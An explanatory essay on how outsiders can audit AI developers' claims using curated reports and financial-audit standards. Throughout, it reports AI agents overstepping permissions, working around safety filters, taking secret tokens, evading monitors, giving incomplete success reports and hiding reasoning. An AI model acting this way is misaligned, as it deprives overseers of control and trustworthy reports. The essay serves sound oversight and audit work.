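# Auditing AI systems whose interactions are private, using only developer-curated reports

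## What outsiders can and cannot see

Auditing an AI system from developer-curated reports means judging its behavior when nearly all the evidence comes from its developer, the company that built it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Developers' models talk with the public and also work inside the companies as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running code and using other software. Each conversation or agent run is an interaction, and its stored record is a transcript, which sometimes includes the reasoning the model wrote out before it acted. Outsiders can read almost none of these transcripts, but they can read curated reports, whose cases, figures or excerpts the developer has chosen.

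In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies. Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives its readers. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company supplies, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at level one and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. In their view, public documents alone provide even less assurance, because they rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

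### Two kinds of private interaction

Usually, at least one person outside the developer could produce a given conversation. The user has a copy of the answer, and a business that connects a model to its own software can keep its own logs. But no outsider can see all the conversations, so outsiders can't work out from a few published ones how common any behaviour is.

Outsiders have no records of the runs that take place inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models as those that perform privileged tasks within a lab, namely AI research, writing training code, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining core infrastructure. Earlier writers counted only systems that the developer keeps for itself. The broader definition seems more useful for an auditor,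 because a model on public sale can also work inside the company with permissions that no customer would give it. OpenAI, for instance, has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. A faulty or compromised model in such a position could distort safety research, put weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of its successors.

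### Why developers keep transcripts private

Developers have some good reasons to withhold conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and data-protection law limits what a company may do with this material. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data, ties the processing to stated purposes and gives extra protection to data on health, religion and sexual life. Deleting names does not always make a conversation anonymous, since details such as a rare disease and a small town may still identify the user.

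Contracts can also prevent a developer from showing conversations to an auditor. A hospital or law firm that builds on a model will normally limit what the developer may do with its data, and some business customers have terms under which the developer keeps no transcripts.

Security and trade secrets are greater concerns for the internal runs. A developer that publishes exactly which signals trigger its filters also shows people how to evade them, and Charnock and colleagues add that models with unintended goals might use the same information. Details of computing resources could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release, and a description of where models work in the training process could reveal a method.

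Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers may withhold information because they fear the scrutiny that would follow if they disclosed that their models work with little human oversight. They concede that public summaries can reduce the damage to a company's reputation but cannot remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it finds. An outsider who finds a gap in a report generally cannot tell which motive produced it.

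Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential, but note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. This is a strong reply to objections based on security and trade secrets, but a weaker one to objections based on privacy law and customer contracts, which can restrict disclosure even to inspectors bound by confidentiality.

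### What developers publish, and who chooses it

A system card is a document that a developer issues with a new model, describing the tests it ran and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and decided which results to include, even those from outside testers. The card also reports that Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). This figure covers only the monitored completions, and it doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 50 million monitored completions, a total invented for illustration, there could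 be nearly 5,000 cases.

In its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI gives the ratio but not the two counts. It also says it has put "universal monitoring" of full agent runs in place for its internal use of such models. For an outside reader, this is an attestation, a developer's formal statement that something is true, given in place of evidence the auditor can examine.

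Risk reports cover more than one model and present the company's case about how likely its systems are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published its second in August 2026, a 186-page report covering February to July. It writes these reports under its own policy. Since April 2026, that policy has let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its governance, request external review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This gives someone other than management a say in who checks the report, though the company still selects the evidence in it.

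A misuse report, or threat-intelligence report, describes people who tried to use a model for crime, espionage or propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, from cyberattacks to weapons development. Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Auditors ask separately whether the events in a record really happened (occurrence) and whether the record includes everything it should (completeness). Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published its own account in July of the method used in one espionage campaign, which reached its targets through hotel WiFi. So far as that account covers the same attacks, it is an independent record, meaning evidence of the same events that the developer did not make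 and cannot alter. It can support occurrence but not completeness, because the operations that Anthropic missed or left out may have no independent record.

Usage studies report statistics on what people do with a model, which programs compute from their conversations. One example is OpenAI's September 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, for which the company supplied the data and helped set the categories. Anthropic took the same approach when it analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. That number includes only accounts that the company caught.

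An incident report covers one failure. For example, OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developer still writes the account, but leaving something out is riskier when the victim is another company with its own logs.

Law has begun to require some reporting but specifies little of what it must contain. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used to develop other models. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification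 Organizations*, conclude that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who runs and pays for the tests, what reaches the public and how people interpret it.

### The reporting chain

The reporting chain from an event to a sentence in a published report has six steps: the interaction occurs, a system stores it, a program or person flags it, staff review it, an author writes it up, and someone approves the text. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page gives a real example, in which the team detects, investigates, attributes and disrupts misuse, strengthens its safeguards and, "when relevant", shares what it learned.

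An invented case shows where information gets lost. A developer asks an agent to speed up a slow data-processing script overnight. When a permission check blocks the agent from writing to a shared folder, it finds an administrator's password in an old log file, uses it to write to the folder, and finishes the job. In its closing message, the agent reports only that the script now runs twice as fast.

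An event can fall outside a developer's report as soon as it occurs. Suppose the next system card covers only the final version of the model, and the event happened in a run of a version from three weeks earlier. Anthropic's September results similarly come from the final snapshots (the versions saved at the end of training) unless otherwise specified. A reader who assumes the card describes everything the model did during development would be wrong, even though the card contains no error.

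The records an auditor needs may not exist. The agent may have worked through a helper program on a machine that keeps no logs, or the company may delete logs after thirty days and the question may come up after forty. Retention also matters to developers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had completed an internal study of how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards.

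If the transcript exists, something has to pick it out from a very large number of others. The invented company's monitor scans for deleted files and unusual network traffic, so it would miss a login with a valid password. Monitors can also fail for long periods without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, highlights the company's disclosure that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had earlier overlooked. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Those tests instructed the model to evade, so they show that it can, not that it tends to. Even so, a count of flags leaves out whatever the monitor missed.

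A person then has to interpret the flagged run correctly. Our invented reviewer, who has three hundred alerts that day, reads the agent's cheerful closing message, sees a badly configured folder and files the case as an engineering fault. Even careful review involves judgement that outsiders cannot repeat. When an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment, Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and published it, but readers have little information with which to dispute the rating.

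A developer may know about the password incident and still leave it out of its report, either because it has better examples or because it counts the incident only as part of a percentage. Choosing notable and novel cases is sensible in a document that warns other companies, but it leaves out the dull misbehaviour that happens every week.

Approval is the last step. The invented company's security staff ask to cut the passage because it would show attackers where to look for passwords. Removing material before publication is called redaction, and in this case it is defensible. In Anthropic's first risk report under its present policy, one appendix appears in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]", so the public does not know even its subject. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do unaided,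 METR's staff had access to a version of the section with five passages missing from the public one, and to answers to more than two dozen questions. For everyone else, those passages are a scope limitation, meaning something relevant that the auditor was unable or not allowed to examine. Wording can also change during approval. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI toned down a statement about AI self-improvement in its November 2026 system card on the day of release.

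Incidents are lost at each stage of reporting, and the losses multiply. In this invented case, suppose the company's agents misused a password 200 times in a year, and 100 of those runs fall within the period and version the report covers. The logs hold 90 of them, the monitor flags 36, reviewers recognise 18 as misuse, the author describes 3 and the approvers pass 2. This can happen without anyone lying. The 2 published incidents are also unlikely to resemble the other 198, since a monitor catches conspicuous runs more easily than subtle ones. This is selection bias, error that arises because the cases people see differ systematically from those they do not see.

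### Who has to judge, and what they have to decide

Regulators decide whether a developer's filing complies with the law, and whether to open an inquiry or demand documents. Their position varies by jurisdiction. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments from 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, sets up a system for recognising qualified evaluators but does not require developers to hire one.

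Researchers must decide which published figures are reliable enough to use in their own work and which claims are worth trying to reproduce. Those who get inside a developer also face limits, including restricted access to model details and very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work temporarily inside a developer's company with privileges similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues already see disputes over what these evaluators may publish.

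A business customer has to decide whether to use the model for a particular job. If the same model drafts emails and screens job applicants, only the screening may need an independent check. Customers rarely get the information they need from the developer to test a system in their own setting, but they can keep transcripts of their own use.

Journalists and commentators choose whether to state a developer's finding as fact or attribute it to the developer. They also decide whether a disclosure deserves praise or suspicion, which is hard because a company that reveals its mistakes can appear worse than one that reveals nothing. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), thezvi credited Anthropic for disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. He called the report a moderately positive update, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

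An insurer deciding whether to cover harm from an AI system, at what premium and with which exclusions, needs to know how severe the losses are and how often they occur. Collections of striking cases give it some information about severity, but estimating frequency also requires information about the events missing from the reports. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have already asked governments to rule on exclusions for AI risks, and they urge governments to decide quickly, whichever way they rule.

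## Restating a developer's claim so that evidence could refute it

Developers often publish claims that are too vague for any evidence to contradict. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up.) Without a definition, a reader can't tell which errors count as severe, or whether the rate is per word, per summary or per patient, so a hospital that found a dangerous error could not show that the claim was false. In 2024 the company reached a settlement with the Texas attorney general over the claim. According to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, Pieces denied wrongdoing but must define the figure publicly and describe how it calculated it, or else hire an independent auditor. The law firm Orrick's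 *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) adds that the obligations last five years and that the duty to disclose applies to any metric or benchmark.

An auditor can make a developer's claim testable by rewriting it before looking for evidence. The new version should specify the behaviour, the interactions the claim covers, the period, how the behaviour is detected, the denominator of any rate (such as conversations or users), and the result that would count against the claim.

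The restated claim must describe behaviour that a person can recognise in a transcript. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI distinguishes criteria, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from constructs, which they can't, such as intelligence. Alignment, roughly how far a model acts as people intend, is a construct. An auditor therefore can't test OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, until someone lists the actions that would count as misaligned.

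The choice of population can change a rate by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains two measures of how often the model breaks the company's harassment policy. About 18% of responses broke it in difficult conversations, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI estimates that 0.056% of turns (single replies) might break it in conversations broadly representative of ordinary traffic. Both figures can be right, but quoting either without its population would mislead readers.

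A restated claim that specifies a period should also specify the versions of the model and the document. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it on three later dates that month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. Anyone who quotes a card should keep a dated copy.

### How many published claims a reader can check

In *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chaudhury asked whether readers could validate developers' claims using only what the developers released alongside them. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only about 13 (21%) were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context in which the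 developer ran the test.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share of directly verifiable claims could be between about 13% and 33%, and another researcher might have written a stricter or looser rubric. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 other claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public testing project at Stanford. On a three-point scale, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. Mahule's share is higher than Chaudhury's, but a claim can be well supported without being directly verifiable, so the results don't conflict. Neither study measured how many claims were false.

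Rewriting a claim deals with ambiguous wording, and a letter to the developer may fill gaps in a test procedure, but lack of access is harder to fix. The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British bodies ran their own evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied largely on internal methods. The paper also credits Anthropic with using a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents to make one evaluation reproducible.

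### What to conclude when a record is silent

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when someone has specified four elements before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent should follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
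- the rule for deciding

This definition is adapted from the conditions accountants check before accepting an engagement. The third element matters most for curated reports, because the developer writes nearly all the records behind them.

One teaching example is an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a named policy, which requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact file beforehand. This is narrower than the firm's claim because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once. The evidence is in the agent's own log, an authorisation server that records approvals, and a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

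An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim about every action. One authentic violation contradicts the claim. The records support it only if every action complies and there is evidence that the records include every action. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

What an auditor can conclude from a missing entry depends on whether the record is complete. In the example, one email went out after a user clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The server's log was complete for that period and contained no approval, so the email violated the policy. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues call this case undecidable because an approval may have existed, and they report the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault. An auditor may have reason to be suspicious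 when a developer doesn't report something, but that suspicion is an inference about the developer's choices and doesn't prove a violation.

They also prove that the audited party's own records can never support a claim about every action. Suppose the claim is that an agent sends emails only with approval, and its log shows two emails, both approved. The log would look the same if the agent had sent a third email without approval and left it out. The claim would then be false, but an auditor who reads only the log couldn't tell. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects only the entries in it. The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate.

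This standard makes almost every sweeping claim in a curated report undecidable, which is correct but gives little help to a customer choosing a product. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, and they leave out sampling, so their rule can't settle a claim that something is rare.

### Four types of claim

Developers claim that something happened, that it happens at a certain rate, that it never happens, or that a safeguard works.

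To show that something happened, a developer needs at least one authentic record that identifies the model and date and gives enough context for a reader to dispute the interpretation. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes asking the model to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. This summary is too short for a reader to check OpenAI's label for the behavior, though developers have little reason to invent their own failures. The event took place in a simulation, with another model producing the software's responses, so it is evidence of what Astra chose to do, but no token was taken from a real service.

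A claim about frequency needs, at minimum, a count of cases in a random sample of the population, the sample's size and an estimate of the detector's errors. AEI, a think tank, reports that OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version. The detector was right in 81% of the cases it flagged and caught 84% of the real ones. If 2.1% is the share it flagged, the true rate is 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.0%. If it had flagged the same share with the same accuracy but caught only 42% of real cases, the true rate would be about 4%.

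Auditors should also convert rates to the same form before comparing them. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate the harassment policy, which means that about 0.047% would. OpenAI's estimate of violating outputs for GPT-5.5 was 0.056%, about a fifth higher. But OpenAI used different conversations for the two estimates and says the method sometimes has significant biases, so the difference may not be real.

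A single authentic counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, but supporting the claim takes evidence that rules out unrecorded cases, such as a complete independent record. A sample with no cases supports only the weaker claim that the rate is below some limit. For example, OpenAI reports that its monitor raised no flags at level 4, the highest severity, in 54,218 simulated tasks with Astra. If a random sample of n cases contains no examples of something, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that limit is about 1 in 18,000, if the monitor misses nothing. OpenAI adds that, apart from synthetic tests, level 4 has only ever triggered as a false positive. Someone judged each of those alarms to be false, so an auditor should ask how many there were and who dismissed them.

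To support a claim that a safeguard works, a developer must at least test the safeguard as deployed on known bad cases and compare the results with those obtained without it. A count of blocked attempts is incomplete, as is a count of flags. OpenAI made such a comparison for a policy that tells its models when to stop and ask the user. In workplace tasks that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Testing only one of these models would have given a poor estimate of the policy's effect on the other.

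Monitors are harder to test because the developer can only try them on misbehaviour it already knows about. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as serious, its monitor for GPT-5.5 gave the right rating 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts it caught 69%. When OpenAI removed the relevant category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind nobody had anticipated, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, the level at which people mainly review transcripts. A developer that claims its monitor catches serious misbehaviour should therefore say whether the claim covers new kinds.

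### Rewriting "the model rarely does X in real use"

OpenAI writes in the Astra card that the model sometimes oversteps its permissions during engineering work, but that "the prevalence of this behavior is very low". A customer could easily read this as a claim that Astra rarely misbehaves in real use. OpenAI's safety overview reports "roughly half as many flags" for Astra as for Sol, and the card gives the counts. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

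| Element | What OpenAI published | Question to send OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Serious flags on 0.063% of tasks, and flags at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% | Which severity levels does "very low" cover? |
| Population | Simulated internal Codex tasks that it could reconstruct, with Astra producing only the final turn | What share of tasks could you not reconstruct? What is the rate in real runs? |
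| Period | It calls the tasks "historical" and gives no dates | When did the original tasks run, and which version of Astra did you test? |
| Detection | An automated monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning | How many tasks without flags did people read, and how many of those contained serious misbehaviour? |
| Denominator | Tasks, each counted once | What is the rate per user, and per hour of agent work? |
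| Refuting result | None | At what rate would you withdraw the words "very low"? |

If minor flags count as misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved in about one task in seven, though these flags mostly concern things like overstated confidence or success. Even the rate of serious cases might worry a large customer. A company running a hypothetical 20,000 such tasks a day would see about a dozen of them daily. The totals also hide an increase in one category, because the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords. A customer with sensitive systems should ask for that count separately.

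The detection method raises a bigger doubt. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may therefore come from reasoning that reveals less. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI found a similar fall, of about 57%, among tasks where neither model showed this awareness. That reasonably addresses the concern about test awareness, but not the one about less revealing reasoning.

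Once it has the answers, the auditor can write a claim like this: "Between 3 and 30 September 2026, the released version of GPT-6 Astra took an action of severity 3 or above in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the tasks that OpenAI staff gave it in Codex, as judged by two reviewers reading a random sample of full transcripts, both flagged and unflagged." The auditor proposes the threshold, and the two sides should agree on it before anyone reads the sample. OpenAI should be able to supply the transcripts if its universal monitoring works as described.

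The published figures give a rough idea of whether evidence would refute the claim. One in 1,000 of the simulated tasks is 54 cases. If all 34 flags were correct, the monitor would need to have caught at least 63% of the serious cases for the true number of serious cases to be 54 or fewer. The 69% catch rate for borderline transcripts in the GPT-5.5 test leaves little margin, and Astra's less revealing reasoning could reduce it. It would also not be surprising if a repeat of the simulation produced 45 flags by chance, and the monitor would then need to have caught 83%.

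If OpenAI doesn't answer, the auditor can still use the narrower claim that an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's final turns as serious in a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, though this doesn't give a rate for real use.

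## Grading the evidence by the standards of financial audit

Once a claim is specific enough to test, the auditor has to decide how much the published evidence for it is worth. Financial auditors follow written rules for this, because most of their evidence also comes from the company they are auditing. The international standard on evidence is ISA 500, one of the International Standards on Auditing, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and many countries adopt. Irish auditors use the version published by their country's audit regulator, IAASA, as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). The American equivalent is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States.

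The IAASB is revising ISA 500. It released a draft in August (IAASB, 2026) and is taking comments until 15 December. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target date for the final text, so auditors still work under the existing standard.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Under both standards, an auditor needs evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on whether the evidence bears on the claim (relevance) and whether the auditor has good reason to believe it (reliability). An auditor needs more evidence when a serious error is more likely, and less when the evidence is good. A full financial audit aims for reasonable assurance, which is high confidence but not certainty, while a lighter review gives only limited assurance.

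Under the PCAOB standard, auditors cannot make up for low-quality evidence by gathering more of the same type. If Anthropic published another 50 misuse cases that it had chosen itself, readers would learn more about how attackers work, but they would be no closer to knowing how many attackers Anthropic had missed.

The relevance of evidence depends partly on its timing and detail. A developer may change a model's safeguards soon after a test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Detail matters because totals can hide what a reader cares about. For example, OpenAI's total of serious flags for Astra hid the rise in flags for credential searches.

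The most relevant evidence is sometimes not the most reliable, as PCAOB staff acknowledged in guidance quoted in CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company's performance supported*. This problem is common with AI developers. OpenAI's own figures are the most relevant evidence of how its agents behave inside the company, but an outsider's test of the public model is more reliable. An auditor should use both, and should not substitute the outsider's test for evidence about the internal runs.

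### What makes a record reliable

Both standards give general rules for judging reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain themselves is better than what they hear about or infer, and an original document is better than a copy. IAASA's edition of ISA 500 also ranks written evidence above oral evidence, and notes that the rules have important exceptions. An outside source may be independent but know too little. For example, a user who complains in a newspaper about a chatbot's answer has no reason to protect the developer, but may not know which version of the model gave it.

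The reliability of a company's internal records also depends on its controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors. For a log of agent runs, these include limits on who can edit or delete entries and an alert when logging stops. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a classifier was a control failure. Any count of dangerous requests that relied on that classifier would be too low, even if nobody had altered a number.

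The draft revision of ISA 500 would make the test of reliability more explicit. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, lists five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor would decide which matter in a given case. Absence of bias is the most useful addition for curated reports, because a report can mislead through its choice of cases even if every case is true and authentic.

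The draft also makes clear that information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied a procedure to it. A reader who copies a percentage from a system card therefore has information but no audit evidence yet. The PCAOB describes seven procedures, and outsiders can use some of them:

- Recalculation checks the arithmetic. OpenAI's 34 serious flags among 54,218 tasks do come to 0.063%, though this doesn't show that 34 is the right number.
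- Reperformance repeats the company's own procedure independently. Anyone can rerun a public test on a public model, but only OpenAI can rerun its internal Codex tasks.
- Analytical procedures look for figures that don't fit together. If a developer's traffic doubled and the number of accounts it banned stayed the same, an auditor should ask why.
- Inquiry means asking people who know, and confirmation means obtaining a written reply directly from a third party.
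- Inspection means examining documents, and outsiders can inspect only what the developer has released.
- Observation means watching others carry out a process, for which outsiders need an invitation.

Even invited observers see only what happens while they are present, and people may work differently when someone is watching. An embedded evaluator who spends one afternoon with the staff who review alerts may see more careful reviews than usual.

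### Information that the company produces

Both standards require an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls meant to ensure them, and to check that it is detailed enough for the purpose. To see why, suppose a company prints a list of its unpaid customer bills, and the auditor picks 50 and finds that all are genuine. If the program that printed the list left out every bill more than a year old, the sample could not reveal the omission.

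A developer's list of flagged agent runs may be incomplete because the person who wrote the query excluded runs that crashed, or runs in which a helper agent did the work. An auditor who receives transcripts from OpenAI, for example, needs to test whether the set is complete before drawing conclusions from it. The auditor can ask what query produced the list, when it was run, and whether the total agrees with a count from another system, such as the one that bills each team for computing time.

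A recent American rule extends this to outside evidence that auditors receive through the company. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must evaluate electronic information that the company received from someone else and then gave to them (PCAOB, 2025). They must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and they must test either whether the company changed it or the controls that would prevent changes.

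This rule applies well to system cards, which often include results from outside testers. The tester may be independent, but the reader sees the result only after the developer has selected, shortened and perhaps reworded it. The auditor should look for the tester's own publication or write to the tester. If neither is possible, the auditor should treat the result as information from the developer.

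### Why management's word is not enough

Financial auditors ask managers to sign written representations, such as a statement that they have disclosed all known frauds. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), these statements are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own for any of the matters they cover. Under the FRC's older British edition of the standard, a reliable representation does not change how much other evidence the auditor needs.

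A written representation can't support the conclusion on its own because it comes from the managers whose account the auditor is checking. They will sign it whether they are honestly mistaken or lying. Spoken answers have the same limit. Under ISA 500, inquiry alone does not ordinarily give enough evidence that a serious error is absent or that a control works.

Representations are still useful. They put a company on record, so that later evidence can contradict a particular statement, and a refusal to sign is also evidence. An auditor could therefore ask OpenAI to state in writing that its monitoring has covered every internal agent run since a named date. If OpenAI agreed, the auditor would still want to see records of the monitor's coverage. If it declined, or offered "substantially all", the auditor would know to look next for unmonitored runs.

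When a company states what it intends to do, there may be little evidence beyond the statement itself. ISA 500 directs auditors to the company's record of carrying out earlier intentions, its reasons for the plan and its ability to follow it. A reader can check a developer's record on safety promises by listing the dated commitments in its older documents and finding out which ones it kept.

### Testing from the report and testing from the source

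The PCAOB treats occurrence and completeness as separate claims, and auditors test them in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor starts from an entry in the accounts and looks for a document that supports it, such as a signed delivery note for a recorded sale. To test completeness, the auditor starts from source documents, such as delivery notes, and checks that each one was recorded in the accounts.

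An audit test is useless if it starts from the wrong records. IAASA gives the example of accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has invented or inflated debts can examine the recorded ones. But the recorded debts are irrelevant to whether the company has left others out, so to check for that the auditor should look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' own statements.

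Developers have a reason to leave a model's misbehaviour out of their reports, just as companies have a reason to leave out debts. They may also want to exaggerate the model's capabilities, as companies may want to exaggerate sales. An auditor should therefore mainly test occurrence (whether the event happened) when a developer boasts that a model solved a hard problem, and completeness (whether anything was left out) when the developer reports few incidents.

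A reader of curated reports can sometimes test occurrence, because the report identifies events to check. If a developer reports that its agents entered another company's systems, the reader can ask that company. Testing completeness requires a list of events compiled independently of the report, which outsiders rarely have. Customers who keep their own transcripts are a partial exception, since they can check whether the failures they saw appear in what the developer published.

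The invented company whose agents misused a password 200 times in a year shows how much an auditor's findings depend on the starting point. The company's report described 2 cases. Of the 100 cases within the report's scope, the logs held 90 and the monitor flagged 36. An auditor who starts from the list of flags will find 34 unpublished cases, and one who starts from the logs will find 88. The 10 cases that were never logged will appear only if the auditor starts from something else, such as the login records of the server that accepted the password.

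Leaving cases out of a report isn't always an error. If a company publishes two cases out of 100 and describes them only as "two examples", the other 98 don't contradict the report, but they would if it had called such events "isolated".

### Confirmation by third parties, and how it failed at Wirecard

An external confirmation is a written reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor. The standard use is to ask a bank how much money a company has on deposit. A confirmation can be excellent evidence because the bank is outside the company, knows the answer and keeps the original record. But it loses most of this value if the company can interfere with communication between the bank and the auditor.

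EY audited the German payments company Wirecard and gave it clean opinions for almost a decade. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* describes how business handled by partner companies in Asia supplied, on paper, half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits. A trustee supposedly held cash linked to that business in escrow accounts.

After the Financial Times published allegations of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned a special investigation from another firm, KPMG, which reported in April 2020. The NZ Herald quotes KPMG as saying it had not received bank statements proving that about €1 billion had arrived at one escrow agent. KPMG also could not conclusively assess whether the bank confirmations given to EY were reliable. According to FinTech Futures' *KPMG's Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*, Wirecard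 had sent EY those confirmations itself. If so, under the auditing standards they were client documents rather than confirmations, and EY should have tested them as such.

EY should have contacted each bank itself to request a written reply sent directly to EY, and should have sought original bank statements for the accounts. Letters from trustees were a weaker substitute because it was the banks that knew the balances.

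BTW Media reports that on 18 June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts and that there were signs of spurious confirmations. According to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, the company announced four days later that the money was missing. Wirecard became insolvent the same month.

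Courts and investigators have not settled every detail of the Wirecard case. A Munich court voided the company's accounts for 2017 and 2018 without deciding whether particular confirmations were forged. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the former head of accounting admitted forging documents KPMG had requested but denied involvement in the wider fraud. A special investigator for the German parliament found serious shortcomings in EY's audits for 2014 to 2016. Auditors are not expected to be experts in detecting forgeries, so they have a further reason to get the reply from the source.

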